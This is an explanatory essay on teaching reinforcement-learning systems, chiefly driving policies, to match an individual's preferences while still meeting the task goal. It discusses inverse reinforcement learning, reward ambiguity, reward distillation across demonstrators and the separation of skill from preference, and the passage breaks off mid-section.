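# Learning how an individual prefers a task to be done, while still meeting the task's goal

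## What does it mean for two people to do the same task differently?

Two drivers take the same three-lane motorway to the same town, and both want to get there quickly and without a collision. One stays in the left lane, while the other keeps right and pulls out only to overtake. They arrive within a minute of each other, and neither has driven badly. They have done the same task in different ways, and each would probably be a little irritated by the other's driving as a passenger.

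A machine that learns a task from data or practice usually learns one way of doing it. Personalisation means adapting the machine to do the task the way a particular person likes, while still doing it well. Driving is the most studied example, but the problem arises wherever people share a goal and pursue it differently. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020) give the example of tennis in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*. Every player wants to win, but some rush the net behind their serve and others wait at the back of the court for a chance to counter.

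People often fail to notice that their own way of doing a task is only one of several. Keyvan Ekbatani, Knoop and Daamen (2015), in *Categorization of the lane change decision process on freeways*, had people drive a car fitted with cameras on a Dutch motorway, then explain their choices while watching the video. The study found four strategies. Some drivers pick a speed and change lanes to hold it, and others do the same but speed up while overtaking. A third group picks a lane and accepts its speed, and a fourth adapts to the surrounding traffic. Every driver thought their own strategy was obvious and expected everyone else to use it. An engineer who programs a car to drive in the "obvious" way is therefore likely to program in just one person's strategy.

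### Policies, rewards and returns

The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. At each moment the driver is in a situation ("state" in textbooks), which consists of the car's lane and speed and the positions and speeds of nearby cars. The driver then takes an action, such as changing lane or slowing down. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that chooses an action in each situation. It is written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. Following a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on to the end of the trip.

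A reward is a number that scores one step. The return is the total reward over the trip, and most methods discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy with the highest possible expected return. The return is "expected" because traffic varies, so the same policy earns different returns on different trips. The system tries actions, collects rewards, and shifts towards the actions that led to higher returns, without being told which action was right.

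*Dynamic Policy Fusion for User Alignment Without Re-Interaction* (Palattuparambil, Karimpanal and Rana, 2024) uses a small simulated motorway. The policy receives the current lane and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and can change lane, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The reward at each step ranges from 0 to 1, increasing with speed and decreasing if there is a collision. A trip lasts 50 steps unless a collision ends it.

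The task objective is what everyone doing the task is trying to achieve, in this case going as fast as possible without hitting anything. The task reward scores each step by that objective and has no term for lanes. A preference within the task is one person's lasting ranking of different ways to do the task, among ways that meet the objective about equally well. Liking the third lane is such a preference, whereas not wanting to arrive would make it a different task. The boundary is a little blurry because following a preference can mean doing slightly worse on the objective. Palattuparambil and colleagues mention travellers who still want to arrive but take quieter roads even though the trip gets slightly longer. A preference reward can score each step by how well it suits the person, though separating it from the task reward by watching behaviour is a separate problem.

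### Why the task leaves room

Most tasks have many good solutions, which leaves room to personalise how they are done. Masood and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient*, point out that standard reinforcement learning aims to master one way of solving a task even where several near-optimal policies exist. A textbook example, which *CAMEO* (2022) repeats, has a walker crossing a grid beside a cliff. One learning algorithm produces a walker that follows the edge, another produces one that takes a longer path further from it, and both walkers get across.

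*Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (2021) makes the idea exact. Write v* for the expected return of the best policy and pick a fraction α between 0 and 1. A policy π counts as near-optimal if

v(π) ≥ α v*.

With α = 0.95, the set contains every policy that earns at least 95% of the best return (assuming returns are positive). A lower α gives a larger set with more varied behaviour. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022) searches such a set for policies that differ as much as possible in the situations they visit.

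The task reward is almost the same for every member of this set, so it gives little reason to pick one over another, but training still picks one. On the simulated motorway of Palattuparambil and colleagues, one policy spends about 11 of 50 steps in the third lane and another spends 30, though their returns differ by less than 3%. The first policy's lane habits are a by-product of training for speed and safety.

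Traffic rules can greatly reduce the acceptable ways to drive, so staying in the left lane of an empty road is a preference in one country but breaks the rules in another. *Lane Change Behavior on Freeways* (Knoop, Keyvan-Ekbatani and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 1,258 Dutch drivers, who must keep right unless overtaking. Shown an empty three-lane motorway, 97% chose the right lane. Of 40 respondents in the United States, 70% chose the centre lane, 20% the right and 10% the left. The American sample is small and was recruited through academic contacts, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference between the countries is too large to be explained by sampling.

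### Preference, skill, circumstances and chance

Two people's trajectories can differ in ways unrelated to their preferences, and a system that copies every difference will wrongly copy those too.

The best evidence that preference exists comes from experiments that hold everything else fixed. In *Trade-off between jerk and time headway as an indicator of driving style*, Itkonen, Pekkanen and colleagues (2017) had 15 people follow the same simulated car for about 30 km each, in the same vehicle on the same road. Some drivers stayed close and abruptly copied every change of speed, while others hung back and drove smoothly. A driver's average gap to the car ahead, measured in seconds, explained 68% of the variation between drivers in jerk, which is how suddenly acceleration changes. Drivers were trading a shorter gap against a smoother drive, and they chose different balances between the two.

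Skill is what a driver is able to do. A novice who brakes late and hard behind a queue may have misjudged how fast the gap was closing, and would rather have braked smoothly. A rough way to tell skill from preference is to ask whether the driver would want the car to do the same. Itkonen and colleagues used a more objective check, comparing driving style with the lifetime distance drivers reported. Distance was almost uncorrelated with jerk (0.04) and only weakly correlated with gap (−0.20), which they took as a sign of learned preference rather than skill. With 15 people, that rules out very little, and distance driven is a crude measure of skill. Skill can also shape preference, since a tennis player with a weak volley has good reason to prefer the back of the court.

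The same person may do a task differently when circumstances change. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A study on young male drivers' performance and cognitive shifts*, had 31 young men drive a 7.1 km city route twice, the second time with cash prizes for the five fastest. When hurrying, they changed lanes 10.2 times on average instead of 8.5 and finished in 14.1 minutes instead of 16.0. The hurried drive typically came a day after the ordinary one, so knowing the route may explain some of the time saved. Lane use also varies with traffic. On the three-lane German motorways in *Highway traffic data* (2019), a larger share of vehicles used the left lane when traffic was heavy and the right lane when it was light.

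A change in circumstances can also look like a change in style. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, put 63 drivers in a simulator and varied the share of automated trucks in the traffic. As trucks went from 20% to 80% of newly generated vehicles, the share of following time that drivers spent less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. This happened because drivers kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars throughout, and had a truck in front of them far more often as the share of trucks rose. Their gaps behind each type of vehicle did not detectably change. An observer who logged only the gaps would have wrongly concluded that the drivers had become more cautious.

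Differences that remain when the person and the circumstances stay the same count as chance. *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data* (2008) includes a recording of one driver who stops three times at red lights and behaves measurably differently in similar situations. Some of this variation presumably comes from unrecorded changes in attention or mood, but it has the same effect as chance on a system that has to learn from the recording.

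The truck experiment directly compared the sizes of these sources of variation. For measures averaged over whole stretches of driving, stable differences between drivers accounted for 52–61% of the variance, while the experimental conditions, including the order of the drives, accounted for 2–10%. The simulated motorway was calm and in clear daylight, and hurry or ice would surely raise the share due to conditions. For single episodes of close following, differences between drivers accounted for only 16% of the variance in the gap a driver aimed for. Differences between drives by the same person accounted for 29%, and differences between episodes within one drive accounted for 55%. Part of that 55% is measurement error, because some episodes lasted only 15 seconds. When Chen, Jiang and colleagues kept only episodes of at least 30 seconds, the share between drivers rose to 37%.

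So a person's way of driving is real and fairly stable, but a single manoeuvre shows little of it. Lane strategies also vary within the same person. In the Dutch survey, 96% of respondents gave at least one answer that put speed first, and 74% gave at least one that put the lane first, so most people used both strategies. Even a perfectly measured, stable difference between two drivers reflects both preference and skill. More recordings will average out chance, but they will not separate preference from skill.

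### What a model learns from everybody at once

Researchers usually train a driving model on human data by pooling the recordings of many drivers and fitting one policy to all of them. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the middle of the road, and half the drivers steer ten degrees left while the other half steer ten degrees right. A model that outputs a single steering angle and is trained to minimise squared error does best by outputting the average, zero degrees, so it drives into the lorry that every driver avoided.

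More sophisticated methods can also fail when demonstrations differ in style, though less crudely. *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) used 80 demonstrations from a racing simulator in which the driver passed another car, sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The researchers first trained a policy by adversarial imitation, in which a second network learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the human's and the policy learns to make them harder to tell apart. This method treats all demonstrations as coming from a single expert, and the resulting policy passed on the right, then swung suddenly to the left once clear of the other car. Li and colleagues think this happened because the second network evaluated one situation-action pair at a time, so a trip that combined parts of both manoeuvres could still pass as human. When they gave the policy an extra input with two possible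 values, and rewarded it for behaving distinguishably under each, it learned both ways of passing without any labels.

A model that outputs probabilities can also represent both options, passing the lorry on the left or on the right. It then passes on the left in half of its trips, whoever is in the car. This avoids the lorry but doesn't match the preference of a passenger who always passes on the right.

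Averaging people's behaviour is not always dangerous, but the result may not suit everyone. In the truck experiment, the gap drivers settled into at a typical motorway speed ranged from 1.0 seconds near one end of the group to 2.4 near the other, with a median of 1.6. A policy that keeps a 1.6-second gap is sensible, but it is too long for some drivers and too short for others. Fitting each driver separately predicted their following somewhat better. A more drastic response is to learn from a single demonstration. Earlier work that Chen, Paleja and colleagues cite found that airline pilots flew a prescribed flight plan so differently that it was more practical to learn from one recorded flight and discard the rest.

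### Two tests for a personalised policy

A personalised policy has to do the task well and in the way the person does it or would like it done. Task performance is the return under the task reward. Match to the person needs a separate measure, such as the share of time a driving policy spends in the driver's preferred lane. A high score on one does not guarantee a high score on the other. Near-optimal policies all have nearly the same return, so comparing returns does not reveal which one suits a given driver. A policy can also stay in the preferred lane and still crash.

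Palattuparambil and colleagues measured both for a user who likes the third lane. Their averages over 200 trips per policy were:

| Policy | Steps in preferred lane (of 50) | Collisions per trip | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the task alone | 10.9 | 0.07 | 40.25 |
| Trained on the preference alone | 31.8 | 0.30 | 28.45 |
| Trained on a weighted sum of both | 11.6 | 0.07 | 38.14 |
| Personalised (a blend of the first two) | 29.9 | 0.06 | 39.27 |

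Only the blended policy does well on both return and lane. The first, third and fourth policies would all be accepted on return alone, although two of them almost ignore the user. Judging only by lane would mean accepting the second policy, which earns 29% less return than the task policy and collides about four times as often.

The split was more extreme in a second environment, a small grid where the task was to reach a target and the user liked a certain region. The weighted-sum policy spent almost half its steps in that region and never reached the target. When the user liked one region and disliked another, the same method reached the target in only about 40% of trips and hardly visited the favoured region.

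A perfect copy of a good driver would pass both tests, but researchers measure match on only a few features, such as lane or gap, and a policy can agree with a person on those while differing on everything else. These experiments are an extreme case because a program stood in for the human user. It scored each trip by how often the trip met the preference, so "match" in the table means time spent in one lane. The experiments don't show whether a real passenger who likes that lane would have enjoyed the ride.

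## Can a person's preference be separated from the goal of the task?

When Palattuparambil and colleagues built a policy for a user who likes the third lane, they had separate scores for the task reward and the user's preference and only had to combine them. A recording of a real driver contains neither score. If it shows a car in the left lane at 120 km/h, the driver may want to arrive soon, like the left lane, or both. When the system later serves someone else, it will drop any part of the goal that it learned as the first driver's preference, and still apply any preference that it learned as part of the goal.

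### Many rewards explain the same driving

Inverse reinforcement learning means finding a reward that would explain observed behaviour, in the sense that no other policy would earn a higher return under it. This test is weak because a reward of zero everywhere passes it for any behaviour, since every policy then earns the same return. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, mention this case to show that the problem has no unique answer, which is usually called reward ambiguity.

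Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which policy is best. Ambiguity causes trouble when rewards agree on the recorded trips but disagree elsewhere. Suppose the left lane was the fastest throughout a driver's recordings. The driver's choice of lane could be explained by a reward for speed, a reward for being in the left lane, or any mixture of the two. But if a slow van is in the left lane, a policy trained for speed changes lanes, while one trained to prefer the left lane stays behind the van.

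Even a perfectly known total would leave the split open. Say a step in the left lane is worth 5 to the driver. That could be 4 for the goal and 1 for the preference, or 1 and 4. Write R₀ for the task reward and S for the preference reward. For any function c,

(R₀ + c) + (S − c) = R₀ + S,

so moving c from the preference to the goal leaves the total, and therefore the behaviour, exactly as it was. More demonstrations of the same task by the same person won't settle this. The extra information has to come from other tasks or from other people, and researchers have tried both.

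### One person, many tasks

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a system that watches one person do a series of tasks. In each task the person maximises

Y = R + θ.

R is the current task's reward, which the system knows, and θ is the person's own reward, which stays the same from task to task. In the paper's parking example, R rewards a car for getting into the space, but a car trained on R alone might box in its neighbours. θ represents the driver's wider idea of good driving, which is hard to write down.

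Because the system knows R, it can use R to measure how much a person will give up for a preference. Suppose a driver stays in the left lane when doing so adds ten seconds to the trip, but leaves it when staying would add thirty. The longest delay the driver will accept to stay in that lane is then between ten and thirty seconds, and a trip on which staying would add twenty seconds would narrow the range.

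Amin and colleagues turn this idea into a proof. In every situation, the person can either stay there or move for good to a reference situation worth zero. They stay if the task's reward R plus their personal reward θ is above zero. Suppose θ lies between −1 and 1. If the person stays when R is 0, θ must be positive, and if they then leave when R is −0.5, θ must be below 0.5. Each task halves the range of possible values, so ten tasks shrink its width from 2 to about 0.002. The same tasks can test all situations at once, because a task can set a different R in each one. The remaining uncertainty about θ is harmless, since two personal rewards lead to the same behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant.

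A system can't always choose its tasks, as when driving on a motorway, so the paper also covers tasks that arrive in any order, even a deliberately unhelpful one. For each task, the system proposes a policy, and the person demonstrates their own only if the proposal falls short of it by more than a tolerance ε. The system keeps a region of personal rewards that fit everything it has seen so far, acts on the one at the centre, and shrinks the region after each demonstration. The number of demonstrations grows no faster than d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of unknown components of θ. The system may never find θ this way, because if the same task keeps coming back, one demonstration is enough to do it well and the repeats give no new information about θ.

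I would expect two problems in practice.

Chen, Paleja and colleagues think it unrealistic to know every task's reward in full. They are surely right about driving, since somebody would have to state what a saved minute is worth relative to a near miss. The other problem is that Amin and colleagues include health, courtesy to pedestrians, and moral and legal principles in θ, and nearly every driver shares some of those. Watching one person on many errands therefore doesn't separate that person's tastes from the rules every driver should follow, though it does separate both from the goal of each errand.

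### Many people, one task

Comparing people can help with that. Chen, Paleja and colleagues call their method Multi-Style Reward Distillation. It takes demonstrations of one task in several styles and models the reward behind style i as

Rᵢ = R₀ + aᵢSᵢ.

R₀ is the task reward, which all styles share. Sᵢ is the preference reward of style i, and aᵢ is a weight that the researchers choose in advance. R₀ and each Sᵢ are neural networks that map a situation and an action to a number. The method treats whatever all the demonstrators pursue as the goal and the rest as style.

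Enforcing this takes a penalty on the size of each Sᵢ, because the equation alone lets reward move freely between R₀ and the Sᵢ. Take three drivers whose total rewards for some step are 5, 6 and 7, with all weights equal to 1. If R₀ is 0, the preferences have to be 5, 6 and 7, and their sizes add up to 18. If R₀ is 6, the preferences are −1, 0 and 1, and their sizes add up to 2. Both splits explain each driver equally well, but the penalty is much lower with R₀ at 6, so training moves the common part into R₀. The penalty also reflects an assumption that people care more about doing the task than about doing it in their own way.

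The rewards come from adversarial training, as in the racing experiment of Li and colleagues, but here the reward is part of the discriminator, the network that tells the demonstrator's steps from the policy's:

Dᵢ(s,a) = exp(Rᵢ(s,a)) / [exp(Rᵢ(s,a)) + πᵢ(a|s)].

Dᵢ is the estimated probability that a step came from the demonstrator. If the policy takes an action with probability 0.2 and exp(Rᵢ) is 0.8, then Dᵢ is 0.8, so the step is probably human. Training pushes Dᵢ up on human steps, which means raising Rᵢ there, and pushes it down on the policy's steps, which means lowering Rᵢ there. Summed over styles, training maximises

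L = Σᵢ { E_demo[log Dᵢ] + E_policy[log(1 − Dᵢ)] − aᵢ E[|Sᵢ|] },

where E is an average over steps and the last term is the penalty. The algorithm goes through the styles in turn, and for each one it does the following:

1. Run the current policy πᵢ for a few trajectories, and draw the same number from that style's demonstrations.
2. Adjust R₀ and Sᵢ to increase L.
3. Score every step of the policy's trajectories with Rᵢ.
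4. Update πᵢ by reinforcement learning to earn a higher score, with a bonus for varied actions so that it keeps exploring.

It repeats this until the results settle, and ends up with one task reward, plus a preference reward and a policy for each style. The task reward, R₀, is learned from every style, and each preference reward, Sᵢ, only from its own. Chen, Paleja and colleagues also considered giving each style a complete reward and pulling these rewards towards R₀. They judged this inefficient, because R₀ would constrain the other rewards before it had learned anything useful.

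### Results on a pendulum, a hopper and a table-tennis robot

The researchers could check a split only if they knew the true parts, so two of the three experiments used artificial demonstrators, which were programs trained to do a task well while behaving differently from one another. In one task, a cart balances a pendulum, and the task reward falls as the pendulum tilts away from upright. The 20 strategies for this task included leaning slightly to one side and rocking the cart back and forth. The other task used a simulated one-legged robot, the hopper, which earned reward for forward speed and had two strategies, hopping and crawling. The baseline was adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains the same way but without the split.

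| Correlation with the true reward | With the split | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward, pendulum | 0.998 | 0.51 |
| Task reward, hopper | 0.943 | 0.89 |
| Preference rewards, pendulum (average of 20) | 0.779 | 0.635 |
| Preference reward, hopping | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Preference reward, crawling | 0.93 | 0.82 |

The task reward learned for the pendulum is the most impressive result. The baseline learned a single reward from all 20 strategies, so that reward mixed the goal with the habits of some of them. The gain over the baseline is much smaller on the hopper.

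The preference results are weaker evidence. For these, the researchers trained the baseline on each strategy separately, and it has no way to remove the goal from what it learns, so it should correlate less well with the preference alone. The pendulum difference is significant on the paper's one-tailed test (p = 0.043), but a two-tailed test would give about 0.086. Still, 16 of the 20 preference rewards scored their own strategy highest.

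A bigger reservation is that the researchers made the artificial demonstrators by adding a diversity reward to a task reward, which is the same form the method assumes. The experiments show that the method can separate two rewards that were added together, but they don't test whether human motives combine this way.

In the table-tennis experiment, ten graduate students guided a robot arm by hand to return balls with push, slice and topspin strokes, both forehand and backhand. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot struck 83% of the balls, and it returned 90% with topspin, its best stroke. The researchers had no true reward to compare with the learned one, so they altered nine recordings to make the return fail. The average task reward fell from 1.476 to 1.284, as it should. But a video showed the participants which stroke to use, and everyone performed all three. The robot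 therefore learned to separate three techniques from the goal of returning the ball, but not how each person prefers to play.

Later results from the same group were less favourable. *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2022) compared the methods on three simulated tasks, with ten demonstrations per task and three trials per method. Multi-Style Reward Distillation earned a slightly better task return than the baseline on the pendulum (−166 against −173), but did worse on a lunar lander (−9,895 against −7,418) and much worse on a two-legged walker (−74,166 against −30,637). So a method whose learned reward correlates well with the true reward on one task may not produce a good policy on another.

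### How much do the assumptions matter?

Multi-Style Reward Distillation needs a label for the style of each demonstration. A car could use the driver's identity, but in the Dutch survey most people gave both speed-first and lane-first answers, so one driver may need several labels. The 2022 method of Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues needs no labels. It blends existing policies to match each new demonstration, and trains a new policy if the blend doesn't fit well enough. Given 100 demonstrations, it produced about eleven strategies. The blend is a weighted average of actions, so an even blend of passing the broken-down lorry on the left and on the right would hit the lorry, though comparing the blend with the demonstration should reveal the mismatch. Shah and colleagues' method also works without labels, sorting trajectories into types while estimating a reward for each type, but somebody has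 to choose the number of types beforehand.

The assumption that the parts add up doesn't rule out any step-by-step reward, because Sᵢ can be any function of the situation and action. But Sᵢ can be hard to interpret. If a driver cares twice as much about speed as everybody else, the difference will appear in Sᵢ as a "preference" for speed, although speed is the goal. Some preferences also concern the whole trip, such as changing lanes at most three times. A score for single steps can't express that unless the description of the situation includes a running count of lane changes.

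The most serious weakness is the assumption that what people share is the goal. Suppose all three demonstrators are Dutch drivers, and each values being in the right lane at 0.3 per step. Leaving this value in their preference rewards adds 0.9 to the penalty, while moving it into the task reward R₀ adds nothing, so training makes keeping right part of the goal. That is a good result in the Netherlands, where the law requires it. But training would do the same with a shared preference that has no such justification, such as a dislike of the lane beside the barrier. If the system later serves an American who likes the centre lane, its task reward will count against that preference, and any safeguard for the task will also protect the Dutch habit.

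A habit can end up in R₀ even if only two of the three drivers have it. Putting 0.3 into R₀ gives a total penalty of 0.3, because the third driver needs a preference of −0.3 to cancel it. Leaving it out gives a penalty of 0.6, 0.3 for each driver with the habit. The majority's habit therefore becomes part of the goal, and a driver who doesn't care about lanes appears to dislike the right lane.

Shah and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they inferred which places are off limits to everyone. They simulated two types of traveller crossing a grid. One type preferred grass, the other preferred rock, and neither could enter water. From 20 unlabelled trajectories, the method correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked ordinary tiles that neither type had visited. Over 50 repetitions, about 13% of the tiles it marked were open. More demonstrations reduced these errors,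 which helps when people missed a tile by accident, but if they all avoid it out of habit, the method needs a demonstrator with different habits.

### Low skill can look like a preference

Both approaches also assume that people are good at getting what they want. Amin and colleagues assume optimal behaviour. Chen, Paleja and colleagues assume nearly optimal behaviour, which they ensured in the table-tennis experiment by keeping only successful returns. Without such a filter, if a novice driver brakes late and hard, the method infers a preference reward for doing so, and the personalised car brakes the same way. Similarly, a model that copies a chess player's style can mistake the player's blunders for preferences.

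Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use almost the same sum, a shared reward plus a personal deviation with a penalty on its size. But they treat the deviation as the demonstrator's error, so they want a policy that follows the shared reward alone. Their method would remove a driver's unusually long gap, while the other method would copy it, because the researchers gave the same term different names. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) goes further by modeling demonstrators as differing only in expertise, so no difference between them can count as a preference.

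A person's behaviour alone doesn't determine what they prefer. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward plus a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into a policy. Observers see only the policy, and for any reward there is some planner that would produce it. A driver who keeps a three-second gap may like long gaps and act on that preference. The same behaviour also fits a driver who hates long gaps and always does the opposite of what they want. The second explanation is absurd, but it fits in every task, so watching more tasks doesn't rule it out. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule it out because reversing both the reward and the planner gives an explanation about as simple as the original. Inferring a preference from behaviour therefore requires some assumption about how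 people fail to do what they want.

Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, assume that unskilled people make random mistakes. In their model, the probability of an action is

P(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s,a)/β),

where Q is roughly the return the person can expect, by their own preferences, after taking action a. β measures lack of skill. If one of two actions is better by 1, a person with β = 0.1 almost always picks it, a person with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time, and a person with β = 10 is close to tossing a coin. Preference determines which action a person favours, and skill determines how reliably they take it. The system starts with a list of combinations of preference and skill, and after each demonstration gives more weight to the combinations that made the observed actions likely. It also has to fix the overall scale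 of the preferences, because doubling them and β together would leave the behaviour unchanged.

In simulation, assuming the wrong skill level lost about 100 times as much value as estimating skill and preference together. This is close to a best case for joint estimation, because the researchers deliberately picked a badly wrong skill level and the simulated people made exactly the kind of mistakes the model assumes. When the true combination of skill and preference wasn't on the system's list, the loss was about six times as large as when it was.

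Carreno-Medrano and colleagues then used recordings of six people who had each marked preferred roads and restricted areas on a warehouse map and steered a robot across it once. Participants 02 and 07 did about equally well on their own maps. They took 130 and 132 steps, went the wrong way along a road 15 times each, and never entered a restricted area. Yet the system rated participant 02 as fairly skilled (β = 0.3) and participant 07 as much less skilled (β = 0.87). Two explanations fit participant 07's recording well. The participant could be skilled but not care about using the roads, or unskilled and not care about avoiding restricted areas. The reported β is an average over both explanations, so it may not accurately describe either.

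More runs would probably help with participant 07, but not with mistakes that a person makes every time. A driver who always brakes late is consistent, so the model will tend to classify late braking as a skilled driver's preference.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) avoids estimating skill. Someone specifies how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best return, and the method keeps every reward consistent with all these limits. Adding a demonstrator can only shrink this set, and sufficiently varied demonstrators can narrow it to the right rewards even if none of them performs well. But the specified limits have to be right, and the method infers a single reward shared by everyone. It cannot distinguish a driver who gives up 5% of the return for a quieter road from one who loses 5% through clumsiness.

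The robot can also ask the person for more demonstrations, aimed at the preferences that the first ones left unclear. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) does this, and allows for the possibility that the person paid attention to different things each time. For participant 07, a useful request would be a trip whose shortest route runs through a restricted area. A skilled person who cares about those areas would go around, and a person who doesn't care would probably drive straight through.

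## How does a system find out what one driver prefers?

A car can collect evidence of its driver's preferences in three ways. It can record how they drive, ask them to choose between two ways of driving, or drive itself and record when they take over. A preference for the left lane might show up clearly in one kind of evidence and not at all in another, and the system can draw wrong conclusions from any of the three.

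### Fitting weights to a person's driving

Most methods that learn from demonstrations assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of the driving such as speed or closeness to the car in front. The features are the same for everybody and the weights are personal. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning finds the weights by treating each recorded trajectory as a choice among all the trajectories the driver could have taken:

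P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Σ exp(θ·f(ζ′)).

Here ζ is the recorded trajectory, f(ζ) is its features added up from start to end, θ is the list of weights, and the sum runs over every available trajectory ζ′. The product θ·f(ζ) is the trajectory's return, so its probability rises exponentially with its return. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues used the same rule for single actions. The rule gets its name because, of all the distributions that match the driver's average features, this one is the most spread out, so using it adds as few assumptions as possible beyond those averages.

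Suppose a driver comes up behind a slow van and can either stay there or overtake. On scales from 0 to 1, staying scores 0.6 for speed and 0.2 for closeness to other cars, while overtaking scores 0.9 and 0.5. If the driver's weights are 5 for speed and −2 for closeness, staying has a return of 2.6 and overtaking 3.5, so the driver overtakes 71% of the time. A driver who has the same weight for speed but minds closeness much more, with a weight of −8, gets a return of 1.4 from staying and 0.5 from overtaking, and overtakes 29% of the time.

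The system learns the weights by comparing the driver's average features with the averages its current weights predict. It raises a feature's weight if the driver's average is higher than predicted, lowers it if the average is lower, and repeats until the averages match. If the driver overtakes the van in seven cases out of ten, weights of 5 and −2.2 make the averages match, but so do weights of 10 and −7.2, because speed and closeness always rise together in this scene. Only a different scene, such as one where the driver can go faster in an empty lane, can resolve this reward ambiguity.

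Matching average features is older than the maximum-entropy formula. Abbeel and Ng used it in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) to copy five driving styles in a simple motorway simulator, from about two minutes of driving in each. The driver avoided collisions and preferred the right lane in one style, stayed in the middle lane even if that meant hitting cars in another, and hit as many cars as possible in a third. The learned policies reproduced both the lane preferences and the collisions. Weights fitted to one person's driving combine the task's goal with that person's preferences, so the policy does the task only as well as the demonstrator was trying to do it.

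Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard (2015), in *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration*, fitted weights to data from real drivers. Because a car has infinitely many possible trajectories, nobody can compute the sum in the formula exactly, so they considered only the best trajectory under the current weights. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, thought this too strict, because people often drive less than perfectly or have several good options. They generated about 30 smooth five-second paths for each scene, combining eleven target speeds with the current lane and the lanes beside it, and simulated how nearby cars would react to each path. The features were speed, acceleration, jerk, closeness to the vehicles in front and behind, collisions, and the braking the path would force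 on others.

Huang and colleagues fitted separate weights to individual drivers on a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101 during the morning rush. They tested the weights by measuring the distance between the driver's actual position after five seconds and the nearest of the model's three most likely paths. This distance was smaller with personal weights than with weights shared by all drivers.

The test was easy, though, because the test data contained much of the same driving as the training data. Each driver supplied only 50 to 70 seconds of driving, which the researchers cut into 50 five-second pieces, using 35 for training and 15 for testing. To fit into so little time, the pieces must have overlapped. The weights may describe how someone drove during a minute of one morning's traffic and fit the same person badly a day later. In the truck experiment, a single episode of following another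 vehicle showed little of a driver's lasting habits.

The choice of features further limits what the method can learn. No feature refers to lanes, so if a driver simply likes the left lane, the method can only attribute this to something the left lane offered at the time, such as more speed. The researchers also fixed the weight on collisions, which is part of the task objective, at a large negative value instead of learning it from the drivers.

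### What a recording leaves out

A more demanding test came in October 2026, in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*. Morales and Ferreri (2026) asked ten pairs of people to drive vehicles like powered wheelchairs side by side through office corridors while holding a conversation, and recorded 409 minutes of driving in total. Nobody in that situation wants to be as far apart or as close together as possible, so most of the features measure how far the driving departs from a preferred value, such as a separation of about 1.4 metres. The maximum-entropy formula then gives each departure a weight.

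Morales and Ferreri left out one pair at a time, fitted the weights to the other nine, and used those weights to rank the movements available to the left-out pair at each moment. The movement the driver made had an average rank of 0.898, where 1 is best and 0.5 is chance. The lowest average for any pair was 0.848.

The model had no data on the people it was tested on, so overlapping recordings can't explain its score. But the score measures what drivers have in common. One set of weights ranked the choices of ten different pairs well, which is useful for building a vehicle that most people will accept but doesn't identify what any one of them likes. Much of the success also came from choosing good features. With equal weights on all features, the model achieved about 70% of the fitted model's improvement over chance, measured by the log probability it gave to the drivers' choices.

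Drivers often went at exactly 1.24 metres per second, the vehicles' top speed. This could be mistaken for a strong preference, but a driver who wanted to go twice as fast would leave the same recording as one who was happy at that speed. Fitting a preferred speed to the drivers' median speeds gave 1.09 metres per second, which Morales and Ferreri replaced with the vehicles' limit. Heavy traffic can also limit a motorist's speed, but without producing a spike at one speed in the data.

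The other problem was that the learned policy averaged two behaviours. Every pair switched every few seconds between riding abreast, about 1.4 metres apart sideways, and riding on a diagonal, about 0.65 metres apart. The policy has a single preferred separation, so it kept to about 1.16 metres, which matches neither formation. This is the same error as steering into the broken-down lorry, though harmless here. Fitting each pair separately wouldn't fix it, because the average is taken over one pair's own behaviour. It is also unclear whether the drivers wanted to switch. They had instructions to ride side by side, and may have drifted out of formation because steering while talking is hard.

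Morales and Ferreri changed several weights by hand after the fitting. A system that scores well at ranking movements one moment at a time can still drive badly, because that test misses faults that build up over a whole run, such as the two vehicles swapping sides.

### Asking people to compare

A passenger who can't drive, or who drives badly, can still say which of two rides they liked better. The usual way to learn from such answers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If trips 1 and 2 have returns G₁ and G₂ under the person's own reward, the probability of choosing trip 1 is

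P(1 over 2) = exp(G₁) / [exp(G₁) + exp(G₂)].

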